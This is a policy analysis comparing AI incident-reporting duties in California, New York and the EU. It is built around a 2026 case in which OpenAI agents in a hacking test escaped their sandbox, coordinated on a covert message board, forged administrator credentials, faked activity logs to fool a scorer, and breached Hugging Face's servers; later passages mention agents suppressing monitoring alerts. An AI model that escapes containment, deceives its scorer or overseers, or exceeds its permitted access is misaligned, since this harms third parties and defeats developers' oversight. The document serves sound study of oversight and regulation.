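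Requiring all four elements makes a duty to report less likely than it looks. Suppose a company's lawyer thinks that each element is 70% likely to be met, and that the doubts are unrelated. The chance that all four are met is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24%, so the lawyer could honestly advise that the company probably need not report. New York's first text required only that the act be on the list and that it be evidence of increased risk, and the same doubts would have left a 49% chance that both were met. California's deadline runs from the discovery of an incident, but under New York's first text, facts that supported a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred were also enough to start the deadline. The New York State Senate's replacement kept that rule but applied it to the narrower definition.

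Deception was also the most important kind of incident when California officials considered OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face and found no duty to report it.

### How the laws count harm

The state laws count harm in people and dollars, but they draw the lines in different places.

| Text | People | Damage | Over what span |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (2024) | "Mass casualties", with no number | At least $500 million | Includes a series of cyberattacks |
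| SB 53, July 2025 | More than 100 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | A single incident, scheme or course of conduct |
| RAISE Act as first signed | 100 or more dead or seriously injured | At least $1 billion | No stated limit |
| SB 53 in force and RAISE Act as amended | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | A single incident |

The last revision of SB 53 widened the definition of catastrophic risk by halving the number of people who must be killed or seriously injured, but narrowed it by removing "scheme, or course of conduct". If an agent stole $200 million from each of ten banks over a month, a prosecutor could have called the thefts a single $2 billion scheme under the July text. A developer could call them ten incidents under the law in force, each well below the $1 billion threshold.

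Harm to people and damage to property are counted separately, so an incident that killed 40 people and destroyed $900 million of property would come close to both limits without reaching either. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage, however large.

The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. An ordinary software error by an AI system could therefore cost $5 billion without meeting the legal definition of catastrophic.

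It is unclear how the definition applies to a disaster that falls short of these totals. Suppose a model evades control and opens the gates of a dam, threatening a town of 3,000 people, and 12 die before engineers close the gates. One could argue that a catastrophic risk materialised and resulted in the 12 deaths, or that it never materialised because fewer than 51 people were killed or badly hurt. The answer makes little difference here, since the deaths would probably be reportable as loss of control anyway. But if the flood had destroyed $600 million of homes and hurt nobody, whether the developer had to report it would depend on the answer.

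### Who or what caused it

The damage is easier to measure than to trace to a model. Under SB 53, the test is whether a developer's work on a frontier model, or its use or release of one, will "materially contribute" to the harm. The model need not be the only or main cause, but the law does not define how large a contribution must be to count as material.

An invented example shows how hard that question can be. Software companies ask an AI model to check their widely used products, and it finds hundreds of flaws. Organisations hurry to install the patches, and within a week faulty ones bring down a bank's payment system, an airline's booking system and a government agency's network.

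The model found the flaws, but managers chose to fix them quickly. Engineers then installed faulty patches, which caused the systems to stop working.

Even if the failures together cost $3 billion, SB 53 would probably not apply. If each came from a different patch, they would be separate incidents, and perhaps none of them cost more than $1 billion. Finding a flaw at somebody's request is also not an unsupervised attack, a weapon or an escape from control. The question of material contribution would come up only if the failures met both of those requirements, and lawyers could argue about it for years.

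Under the first version of New York's act, a developer was responsible for harm inflicted by an intervening human only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in the harm, the person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable, and better design or safeguards could have reasonably prevented or reduced the harm. Investigators of the faulty patches could at least have worked through these conditions in order. Rushed patching was foreseeable, but a developer probably could not have prevented it by redesigning its model. The amended act omits this test but still lets a large developer argue that some other person or factor was responsible.

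SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care that a model's actions, and any critical harm that followed, could be "accurately and reliably attributed" to that model. SB 53 has no such duty. A law that relies on realized harm depends on records that connect the harm to a model, but LaRoche pointed out that the state laws do not say what evidence developers must keep.

### When the clock starts

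The reporting section of California's law gives developers 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency. New York's amended act allows 72 hours, and reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services.

The event that starts the reporting period matters more than whether the period lasts 15 days, as in California, or three, as in New York. Suppose thieves copy a model's weights on March 1 and the developer notices the same day. On September 1 somebody uses the copy in an attack that injures a hospital patient, and on September 10 the developer learns that the copy was used in the attack. California's deadline is September 25, 208 days after the theft, and New York's is September 13. Under New York's first text, the developer would have had to report by March 4 if the theft was evidence of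 an increased risk of critical harm.

Both states also require a developer to tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. This rule applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents. Stolen model weights that threaten lives do not qualify until somebody has been hurt. Only deception by a model could trigger the rule before any harm, so the rule can give authorities warning of further injuries but rarely of the first.

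The drafters may not have intended this. In its September analysis, the committee gives the example of a developer that must alert law enforcement immediately because it has detected that its model helped develop a bioweapon. But a bioweapon that has harmed nobody does not obviously fit any of the four kinds of incident. Any sensible developer would call the police anyway, but the text does not clearly require it to.

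Members of the public can also warn the state earlier by filing reports, though the Office of Emergency Services may choose not to review them. California protects employees who work on these risks if they tell the Attorney General about a specific and substantial danger that a catastrophic risk creates. This protection applies even if no one has been injured, but it helps only if an employee is willing to come forward. New York's amended act has no equivalent protection.

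### Thresholds and internal use

Other parts of SB 53 apply before any incident occurs. The law covers frontier developers, defined as companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A large frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Koessler and colleagues would use computing power in roughly this way, as a first filter.

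Large developers must also follow the frameworks they publish, so the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex became a legal matter. A framework must describe how the developer defines and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, but California does not set those thresholds itself. Each violation can bring a civil penalty of up to $1 million. A company that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days.

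A fine of $1 million is at most 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company large enough to face it. Delaying a major model could cost many times more. The penalty probably deters companies mainly through embarrassment and the risk that a court will publicly find that a company broke its commitments.

The law also covers developers' internal use of their models, which incident reports cover only after something has gone wrong. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use. They must do this every three months unless they specify another reasonable schedule. In New York, the regulator must agree to any other schedule.

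Officials could learn from these summaries that a model keeps getting round its monitors, long before anyone is hurt. But the provision does not require the summaries to list near misses, and they cover only what the developer has chosen to assess. The July text would have made developers publish their internal-use assessments, but the September amendments replaced publication with confidential summaries that only officials who need the information may read. Outsiders therefore cannot check the summaries against a company's conduct, as they can, at least in part, with its published framework.

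SB 53 therefore uses all three triggers for different duties. A capability threshold, defined by the developer, triggers safeguards. Certain kinds of deception trigger a report to the state as observed events, while other cases require a report only when harm has occurred. Reporting is the lightest duty, yet it mostly has the latest trigger, even though weaker and earlier evidence would justify it.

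### One definition in three states

Illinois copied California's definition of a critical safety incident in SB 315. Because three states now use the same wording, a developer can use one procedure to decide what to report, which saves time when it has only 72 hours. The three laws also share the same gaps. For example, the theft of model weights is not a critical safety incident in any of the three states if it has injured nobody, and closing that gap in all of them would require action by three legislatures or a federal law.

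### Four events under New York's old and new wording

Four invented events show what New York's amendment changed. In each, the developer is large enough for the law to apply.

| Event | RAISE Act as first signed | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|
| An agent doing routine coding rents an outside server without being asked and starts a second agent there. Staff shut both down within the hour. | Probably reportable | Not reportable |
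| Thieves copy the weights of a model with strong hacking skills. Nobody has used the copy yet. | Reportable | Not reportable |
| A model that checks other models for dangerous behaviour skips some of the checks and writes false results to hide this from staff. | Reportable | Arguable |
| An agent running a warehouse overrides a stop command, and a forklift breaks a worker's leg. | Doubtful | Reportable if this is loss of control |

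The agent that rented a server did something no user had requested and showed that it could set up another agent outside the company's systems. That is fairly good evidence of increased risk, though a developer could argue that a second coding agent would never have killed 100 people. Under the amended act, this argument would not matter, because nobody was injured and the agent deceived nobody.

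The stolen weights are the easiest case under the first text, which explicitly listed theft. Criminals having a model with strong hacking skills is plainly evidence of an increased risk of critical harm.

The model that falsified its checks meets three of the four elements of deception. It misled its developer, undermined the developer's monitoring, and did so in ordinary work. Whether the developer must report depends on the fourth, increased catastrophic risk. The case for reporting is strong if the skipped checks concerned help with biological weapons, but if they concerned rude language, that risk has hardly changed.

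The forklift accident is the exception, because the amended act covers it more clearly than the original did. A broken leg is bodily injury, and the amended act does not require the injury to be serious. Under the original act, the developer could reasonably have concluded that the accident was not evidence of an increased risk of a disaster with at least 100 victims. However, the accident is probably the least informative of the four events as a warning of catastrophe.

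### Are the narrow definitions justified?

Hochul's complaint about vague wording had some basis. Agents are useful because they now take many steps that nobody specifically requested. If a company's agents ran a million sessions a day and went beyond their instructions in one of every 1,000, staff would have to sort through 1,000 possible safety incidents a day, with 72 hours for each. The phrase about demonstrable evidence would exclude most of them, but somebody would have to decide which ones. A cautious company might report far too much and leave officials to find the few cases that mattered, while a less scrupulous one could report nothing and argue that the evidence was never demonstrable.

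There is also a political argument for a narrow duty. SB 1047 covered near misses and never became law. SB 53 won the support of Anthropic and a wide coalition, and Newsom signed it. Enacting a weaker duty may protect people better than proposing a stronger one that a governor vetoes, and legislators can build on it once they have some experience. According to the July analysis, critics think the evidence of danger is still too thin to justify more, and that early rules could stifle innovation.

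That last argument works better against a ban or a licence than against a duty to report. If the evidence is thin, reports are one of the easiest ways to improve it. The working group Newsom set up after the veto recommended combining mandatory reports from developers with voluntary ones from users to build evidence as fast as possible. It also compared AI companies with the tobacco industry, which knew about the dangers of its product and concealed them.

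Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) compared SB 53 with ten principles of AI governance, including safety and accountability. It found that the law met them only partly or vaguely, and judged it "foundational but limited". The finding of vagueness matters because narrow definitions are usually defended on the grounds that people can tell when they apply, and SB 53's definition is narrow without being especially clear. It leaves "loss of control" undefined and requires developers to detect a material increase in the risk of a catastrophe. The late amendments removed the July text's clearest early trigger, unauthorised access to a model's weights, and attached the vaguest condition in the definition to deception.

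The case for narrowing the trigger is therefore much stronger for some incidents than for others. Unrequested behaviour by an agent is common and usually harmless, so a trigger based on it needs a strict filter. Theft of a frontier model's weights should be rare, a company can usually recognise it, and nobody can undo it. The July wording was perhaps too broad, since it might have covered an engineer who opened the wrong folder. Limiting it to weights that leave the company's control would have solved that problem without requiring an injury.

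New York could restore part of what it removed without another vote by the legislature. Its amended act lets the new office in the Department of Financial Services make rules and "consider additional reporting or publication requirements" that would help safety and transparency. California's agency has no comparable general power. A rule requiring notice of stolen weights within 72 hours would seem to fit the wording, though a developer could object that the act contained such a rule in December 2025 and the legislature repealed it three months later.

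## The breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models in 2026

SB 53 had been in force for just over six months when AI agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills internally, and nobody had told them to leave the test environment or attack another company. Nobody reported an injury, and California officials concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the breach.

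### Warnings in May and June

OpenAI's agents had been exceeding their limits during training since at least May. Many of them worked in sandboxes without internet access, but they could install software through a shared internal service. OpenAI writes in its technical report that on May 12 an agent needed a file it could not reach, so it left a note in the service asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, so agents that were supposed to work separately came to use the service as a message board.

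By May 26, agents had used a flaw in the service to reach the internet. An internal team noticed the messages and the internet access at about that time. On June 26, agents taking a hacking test gained administrator rights over the service. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and the staff who responded traced the activity to the test and the message board. They advised that there was no need to stop the test.

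Heavy use by the agents crashed the service on July 4. Security staff found that agents had taken control of the service, so they took it offline and rebuilt it, which also wiped the message board. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on July 7. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the July incident did not know that the board existed or understand what it meant. Staff had noticed the board in May and again in June, but that information had not reached those leaders.

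### The test and the attack

The test, ExploitGym, asks an agent to exploit a weakness in software and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI wanted to measure its models' full ability, so it ran them without the filters that its products use to block dangerous hacking. It tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use, and a prototype that only a few staff used for research. The prototype, which OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, did most of the damage.

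Some of the tasks may have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. The agents rarely gave up, and the longer they worked, the more likely they were to look for a way out of the sandbox.

On July 8, agents got back onto the internet and set up a new board. Two days later, one of them found 14 working Hugging Face login credentials that users had accidentally exposed online and shared them with the others. Between July 11 and 13, agents used credentials like these, together with unknown flaws in Hugging Face's systems, to run their own commands on 41 of the company's servers. They gained administrator access to parts of its infrastructure and downloaded four private collections of source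 code.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research organisation, examined the agents' records. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, they found that about 1,200 agents had used the new board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents joined the attack. In its own analysis, Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, or about five a minute, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

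OpenAI first said that the models were trying to get the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that most of the agents were instead trying to find out how the automated scorer worked. The agents had already worked out how to produce the flags, but they expected the scorer to reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how flags were obtained, so the agents could have submitted theirs days earlier, and the attack did not improve their scores.

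The investigation also gives some idea of the agents' propensity to misbehave. When the attack began, 533 agents were active on the board and already cheating together. More than 90% of them quickly joined the attack, although they recognised in their written reasoning that it was outside their task. But most agents never used the board. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands, and even if the total was only 20,000, about 94% stayed off it. A tester who ran each agent alone would have seen little of this group behaviour.

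### Who found out, and when

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and cut off the agents' access on July 13. It disclosed the breach on July 16 and said an autonomous agent was responsible. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, the company said it did not know which model powered the agent. Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible.

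On July 17, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the breach had affected its data. An alert on July 19 led OpenAI's staff to investigate unusual activity on their own network. On July 20, they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed that two of the credentials matched ones it had already replaced. OpenAI (2026) announced its models' role on July 21. The discovery that OpenAI's models had caused the breach came nine days after it began.

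OpenAI first revealed the message board on August 5, at the Black Hat security conference, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). State officials gave California legislators their view at a hearing on August 10, more than two weeks before OpenAI's technical report and the outside investigation both came out on August 26.

### What the investigators could not examine

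Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI limited their investigation to the period from June 26 to July 13, which excluded the warnings in May, the continued attack on OpenAI's own systems after July 13, and the days when the company worked out its role. They also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security damage or the quality of its response.

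The investigators could not run the prototype, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they say so. METR took no payment, but the investigators used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They needed this access because the transcripts were too long for three people to read. AI agents did much of the reading, and the investigators describe these agents as "often-unreliable".

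OpenAI was fairly open within these limits. It invited the investigators back twice and gave them a much fuller set of transcripts after they pointed out gaps. But the investigators acknowledge that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in affected some of their drafting decisions. Their report is strong evidence of what the agents did, but it doesn't help in deciding whether OpenAI should have stopped them sooner, which is the question Nathan Calvin of Encode raised with the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

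### What the capability rating did not prevent

OpenAI had rated GPT-5.3-Codex High for cybersecurity in February, so the later GPT-5.6 Sol was very probably High too. Neither model in the breach had been rated Critical, a rating OpenAI first gave in September, to Astra. OpenAI's July announcement gave no rating for the prototype but called it "even more capable" than GPT-5.6 Sol. The company promised to review the incident under its Preparedness Framework after its investigation.

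A High rating requires safeguards for a model's release and for large-scale internal deployment. OpenAI might say that a hacking test is neither, since a few staff were using the prototype for research. A critic could answer that running tens of thousands of agents with a route to the internet is large-scale by any ordinary standard. The meaning of "large-scale internal deployment" was also disputed in the case of GPT-5.3-Codex, and outsiders still could not see how OpenAI was using its models.

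The safeguards would probably have helped if they had been on. In OpenAI's later experiments, a model's tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than 100-fold when it ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. These results are preliminary and come from the company whose safeguards failed, but the effect is large enough to be hard to dismiss.

OpenAI had a sound reason to turn off some protections, because testers cannot measure how well a model hacks if it refuses to do so. This justifies testing without refusals and filters, but not without monitoring, which does not affect the model's ability. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Rules based on capability thresholds therefore need to require containment during testing, especially since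 developers have to run dangerous tests to find out whether a model has crossed the threshold.

The breach was also evidence of capability. OpenAI wrote in August that agents had shown they could "successfully attack hardened production environments". This is close to its description of a Critical model, though it is debatable whether Hugging Face and OpenAI's own network count as the "many" well-protected systems the description requires.

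### The four elements of deception in SB 53

Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident in SB 53 require harm of a scale or kind that the breach did not cause. Of these, loss of control comes closest to fitting the breach, but it requires death or bodily injury. Under the bill's July 2025 text, financial or property damage would have been enough, so the cost of cleaning up Hugging Face's systems might well have made the breach reportable.

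The remaining category is deception of the developer. In July, when little was public, Arnold and Llerena (2026) applied this category to the breach in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. They thought the breach might meet one or more of the category's elements, but that it was far from clear it met them all. The August reports supply much of the information they lacked.

*Deceptive techniques against the developer.* Arnold and Llerena noted that the models had tried to pass OpenAI's test with stolen information. At the time, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the models had tried to hide this or had simply used every available means. Wijk and colleagues found that some had tried to hide it. Agents developed a way to make their activity records show one command while a different one ran, and at least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, contained faked entries. All the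 fakes the investigators found were small tests, but they could not rule out having missed better ones.

The secret messages are weaker evidence of deception than a falsified record. OpenAI had not authorised the board, but an unauthorised channel is not necessarily deceptive, and staff who looked at the service could see the messages. An agent that sends such messages has broken a rule about working alone, but falsifying its record is much closer to the ordinary meaning of deception because it gives the developer false information.

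OpenAI could still object that the agents were not trying to deceive any person. In every case Wijk and colleagues saw, the agents' reasoning about faking records concerned the automated scorer. But OpenAI ran that scorer and relied on its results to judge what its models could do, so a model that fooled the scorer would also have misled OpenAI. The August findings make it more likely than not that this element was met.

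*To subvert controls or monitoring.* The agents were trying to defeat a check for cheating, which is a kind of monitoring, though a lawyer could argue that a scorer measures performance and is neither a control nor a monitor. OpenAI had not switched on any check for cheating. That matters a great deal if "to subvert" requires success, but not if it refers to the model's aim.

The two August reports also seem to disagree about what the fakes achieved. OpenAI wrote that no attempt it observed had affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately receive. Wijk and colleagues found faked output in the transcripts OpenAI gave them, and they guessed that a scoring model would have been given such transcripts. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI's monitors used a separate record, or if the visible steps an agent took to set up a fake were enough to expose it. An outsider cannot tell which without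 seeing the monitors' logs.

A stronger argument for this element has become available since July. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents forged administrator credentials, and the company's internal service accepted them. Clearly, access rights are a control and a forged credential is false. The objection is that the forgery deceived software rather than OpenAI, and that on this reading nearly every break-in with a fake login would count as deception.

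Some press accounts treated the law's exception for evaluations designed to elicit the behaviour in question as decisive. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exception more narrowly, and its wording supports them. OpenAI designed the test to elicit hacking against assigned targets inside a sandbox, not false records or an attack on a real company. The exception also cannot cover the messages in May, because agents wrote them during training.

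Arnold and Llerena considered *materially increased catastrophic risk* the hardest element to satisfy. Most improvements to a model raise the potential consequences of its actions, and an incident with limited financial damage and no injuries falls far short of the law's definition of a catastrophe.

The August evidence strengthens the case that the breach showed a material increase in risk. SB 53's list of routes to catastrophe includes a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and an escape from the developer's control, and the agents did both. Wijk and colleagues found that, by working together, agents had reached milestones that even long-running agents of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. OpenAI would struggle to argue that the breach showed no material increase in risk after describing the abilities on display as "a critical shift in the security landscape"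 and calling the incident a "warning shot".

But the clause connects the risk to the deception. The case for increased risk is fairly good if officials look at the whole incident, but weak if they look only at the deceptive acts, because the faked records were small tests that did not help the agents break into anything. The forged credentials fall between these cases, because they gave agents real power over OpenAI's systems.

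On the August evidence, the breach probably meets the first three elements and may or may not meet the fourth, so it is much closer to a reportable incident than it looked in July. But this is an odd basis for a reporting duty, because officials needed a 37-page technical report and an outside investigation to judge whether they should have received a short summary. As Arnold and Llerena argue, a reporting law should not depend on somebody already having the facts it exists to bring to light.

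### California's decision

At the hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told legislators that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. A spokesperson for the office told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". This is a fair description of the law's purpose, but it doesn't explain which part of the reporting threshold the breach failed to meet. Cybersecurity incidents include both ordinary data breaches at AI companies and attacks by the companies' own agents, and SB 53 exists because of such attacks.

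Snow's conclusion was reasonable on August 10, when the evidence of faked records was not yet public. But the timing is a problem for the law. If OpenAI discovered a critical safety incident on July 20, it had until August 4 to report it. The strongest evidence for requiring a report became public 22 days after that deadline. Until then, only people working for or with OpenAI, the company that would have had to report, could apply the deception clause properly.

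Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said at the hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. When an office receives no report, it cannot easily tell whether nothing happened, the developer judged an incident to fall below the threshold, or the developer ignored the law. In this case, Hugging Face's disclosure showed that an incident had happened, but an attack confined to OpenAI's own network would have had no outside victim to disclose it.

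### Would SB 1047 have covered it?

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, told KQED in July that he still thought SB 53 was strong. He later told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident because it had "multiple state pathways to trigger the bill". Wiener was running for Congress and had an interest in defending the vetoed bill, but its text considerably supports his claim.

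The breach fits two of the four kinds of incident listed in SB 1047, because the agents acted on their own in ways that no user had requested and the controls meant to isolate them failed critically. Neither kind required injury or deception, so the arguments about scorers and forged credentials would have been irrelevant.

The incident also had to demonstrably increase the risk of a critical harm, such as a hugely damaging attack on critical infrastructure. Hugging Face is not infrastructure like a power grid, but one could argue that hundreds of agents with stolen credentials and control of another company's servers made a much worse attack more likely for two and a half days. One could also argue that the breach only revealed an existing danger, a case that New York's first text would have covered more clearly. SB 1047 would also have applied only if the models were large and expensive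 enough. OpenAI describes the prototype as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, so that condition was probably met. Wiener's claim is likely, but not certain, to be right under the bill's text.

SB 1047 would have done little to speed up disclosure of the breach itself. Its 72-hour reporting deadline would have fallen on July 23 if counted from when OpenAI identified its models' role, and OpenAI told the public on July 21. The bill could have made more difference after July 5, when staff found that agents had taken over an internal service. A report on that takeover would have been due by July 8, three days before the breach. But OpenAI would first have had to judge that the takeover raised the risk of a critical harm, and its leaders did not yet understand what the agents were doing.

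The bill's other provisions would have helped less than its supporters suggest. It required developers to assess a model's dangerous capabilities before using it for anything other than training or evaluation, but the breach happened during an evaluation. It also required developers to be able to shut a model down, which OpenAI could already do. OpenAI stopped the test within hours of understanding the problem, but in June it lacked a reason to do so. Annual outside audits might have found the weak sandbox, but only if the auditors had examined research systems as well as products.

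### What the breach cost

Hugging Face lost control of some of its servers, private source code and a large number of internal credentials. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Hugging Face found that the agents accessed five customer datasets and affected no other customer-facing models, datasets or applications. OpenAI's assurance that the incident did not affect customer data refers to its own customers.

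The agents also used other people's accounts on four outside services and broke into an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal. OpenAI had to rebuild part of its research network, and on July 25 it stopped all work with the prototype. Nothing in the published reports suggests that these losses came close to $1 billion.

The breach would rank only as a deviation on Stix and colleagues' scale of damage, even though OpenAI took nine days to notice that it had lost control of the agents. The damage depended heavily on the agents' goal, which was to find clues about a test. Agents trying to destroy data could have done far more damage with the same access.

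### Investigations and lawsuits

State attorneys general could act without a reporting violation. In early August, 15 of them, led by Iowa's, told OpenAI to preserve its records (MLex, *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials*, 2026). In their letter, quoted by City & State PA (2026), they argued that OpenAI might have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws. Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena under consumer-protection law on August 24 (MLex, *OpenAI facing investigation by Alabama AG into AI-driven Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

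These officials were working from incomplete facts. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* described the experimental model as "released", though OpenAI had never meant to release it. The mistake matters because consumer-protection law applies much more readily to a product that people buy than to a prototype they never see.

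California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September, served a subpoena on September 30 and sued OpenAI on November 16. The lawsuit relies on two older areas of law. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General, 2026), Bonta alleges that OpenAI's unsafe testing is a public nuisance because it endangers the public. He also alleges that the company, partly by misleading people about its safeguards, broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices.

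Neither claim depends on SB 53's definition of an incident. The nuisance claim is about danger, so Bonta does not have to show that anyone was hurt. The deception claim alleges that OpenAI, rather than its model, deceived people, based on the difference between what the company promised and what it did. Under either claim, a court could consider near misses that SB 53 leaves out. But a lawsuit filed four months after an incident is too late to warn anyone about it.

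The investigation produced information that the reporting law had not. According to Xinhua, the complaint states that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, and that it had made only 27 of them public. Bonta's office also complains that OpenAI did not answer its detailed questions about the incidents. In the view of the state's emergency office, OpenAI did not have to report the most serious known incident.

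The complaint also cites events that resemble deception more closely than the breach does. According to Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026), Bonta noted OpenAI's October report that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Because this happened in internal deployment, the exception for evaluations would be much harder to invoke.

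OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit appears to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He cited the technical and independent reports as evidence of transparency. Anthropic and Meta have disclosed unauthorised access by their own models, which gives his first point some support. But his reply does not answer the allegation that OpenAI kept most of its incidents from the public.

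Bonta is seeking court orders to change OpenAI's practices, the surrender of profits, and penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would total $400,000. It might instead count each customer OpenAI misled, and a million customers would bring the total to $5 billion. The orders would probably matter more than a $400,000 penalty, but possibly less than a $5 billion one.

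Four days before Bonta sued, a group of nonprofits filed *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (Irreplaceable Education Fund, 2026) against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX. The complaint opens with the Hugging Face breach and uses it as evidence against the whole industry. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* mentions reports that the Federal Trade Commission was also likely to escalate an inquiry into OpenAI and other developers.

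### When each trigger was met

The agents first got into Hugging Face's systems on July 11, so lead time runs back from that date.

| Trigger | When it was met | Lead time | Who could have known at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| High capability in cybersecurity | Very probably before the test, for GPT-5.6 Sol | Up to five months, counting from OpenAI's first High model in February | OpenAI, and outside testers for the released model only |
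| Agents reach the internet without permission | May 26 | 46 days | The OpenAI team that noticed it |
| Deception under SB 53, if forged credentials count | June 26 | 15 days | OpenAI, from its own records |
| Alert about agents in the hacking test | June 27 | 14 days | OpenAI's on-call staff |
| Staff find that agents have taken over an internal service | July 5 | 6 days | OpenAI's security staff and the leaders of its response |
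| Damage to another company | July 11 | None | Hugging Face, within days |
| Death or bodily injury | Not met | None | Nobody |

The capability trigger came first, but it would also have applied to every other test of a High model, most of which led to no known attack on a company. The events in May and June were much more specific to the breach, because they involved the same internal service, the same kind of message board and, from June 26, the same test. A duty to report unauthorised internet access within 72 hours would have brought the matter to an official by May 29, six weeks before the breach. Somebody at OpenAI would also have had to write down what the agents were doing, which might have been enough to get the information to the leaders who lacked it in July.

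No outsider could have checked any of those events when they happened. Hugging Face was the first outsider with evidence, but only of the damage. From July 13 to July 20, it knew what the attackers had done but not whose models they were. During that time, OpenAI had records of the agents' activity but did not know that they had attacked anyone. The two companies connected the harm to its cause only after comparing stolen credentials.

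## The European Union's definition of a serious incident

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. It did not have to report the breach in California, according to officials there. In July 2025, China and the EU were the only jurisdictions that required incident reports for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). Commentators disagree about whether the AI Act required OpenAI to report the breach, because the Act defines a reportable incident by the harm it causes and the breach injured nobody.

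### Duties that begin with capability

The AI Act's strictest rules for developers apply to general-purpose models "with systemic risk", broadly those whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because capability is hard to measure, the Act presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a tenth of the amount in SB 53. A developer may argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission may add models below that threshold. Koessler and colleagues would use computing power only to select models for closer scrutiny, whereas in the EU it triggers all the duties in Article 55, though how much a developer must do depends on the risks it finds.

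Article 55 requires a developer to evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, keep it secure, and report serious incidents, but it gives few details. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio et al., 2025) provides more detail in a set of voluntary commitments that OpenAI and others have signed. Its safety chapter lists loss of control as one of four systemic risks that every signatory must assess, along with cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Loss of control here means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

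Signatories must consider a model's propensities as well as its capabilities. The developer of the hypothetical network agent would therefore have to examine both whether the agent could disable monitors and how often it did so without being asked. BCLP, a law firm, notes that a developer must send the AI Office a report on a model's risks and safeguards before putting the model on the market.

Observed events matter under the Code too. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, points out that the AI Act never mentions near misses, while the Code mentions them in three places. A signatory must reassess its whole safety framework if serious incidents or near misses suggest that the risks are no longer acceptable. Near misses can also be grounds for updating the report on a model, and signatories must draw on them when they identify risks. The invented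 agent's act in June could have led to a review inside the company, and perhaps to an updated report. The company would not have had to file an incident report, because the Act requires one only when harm has occurred.

### Four kinds of harm

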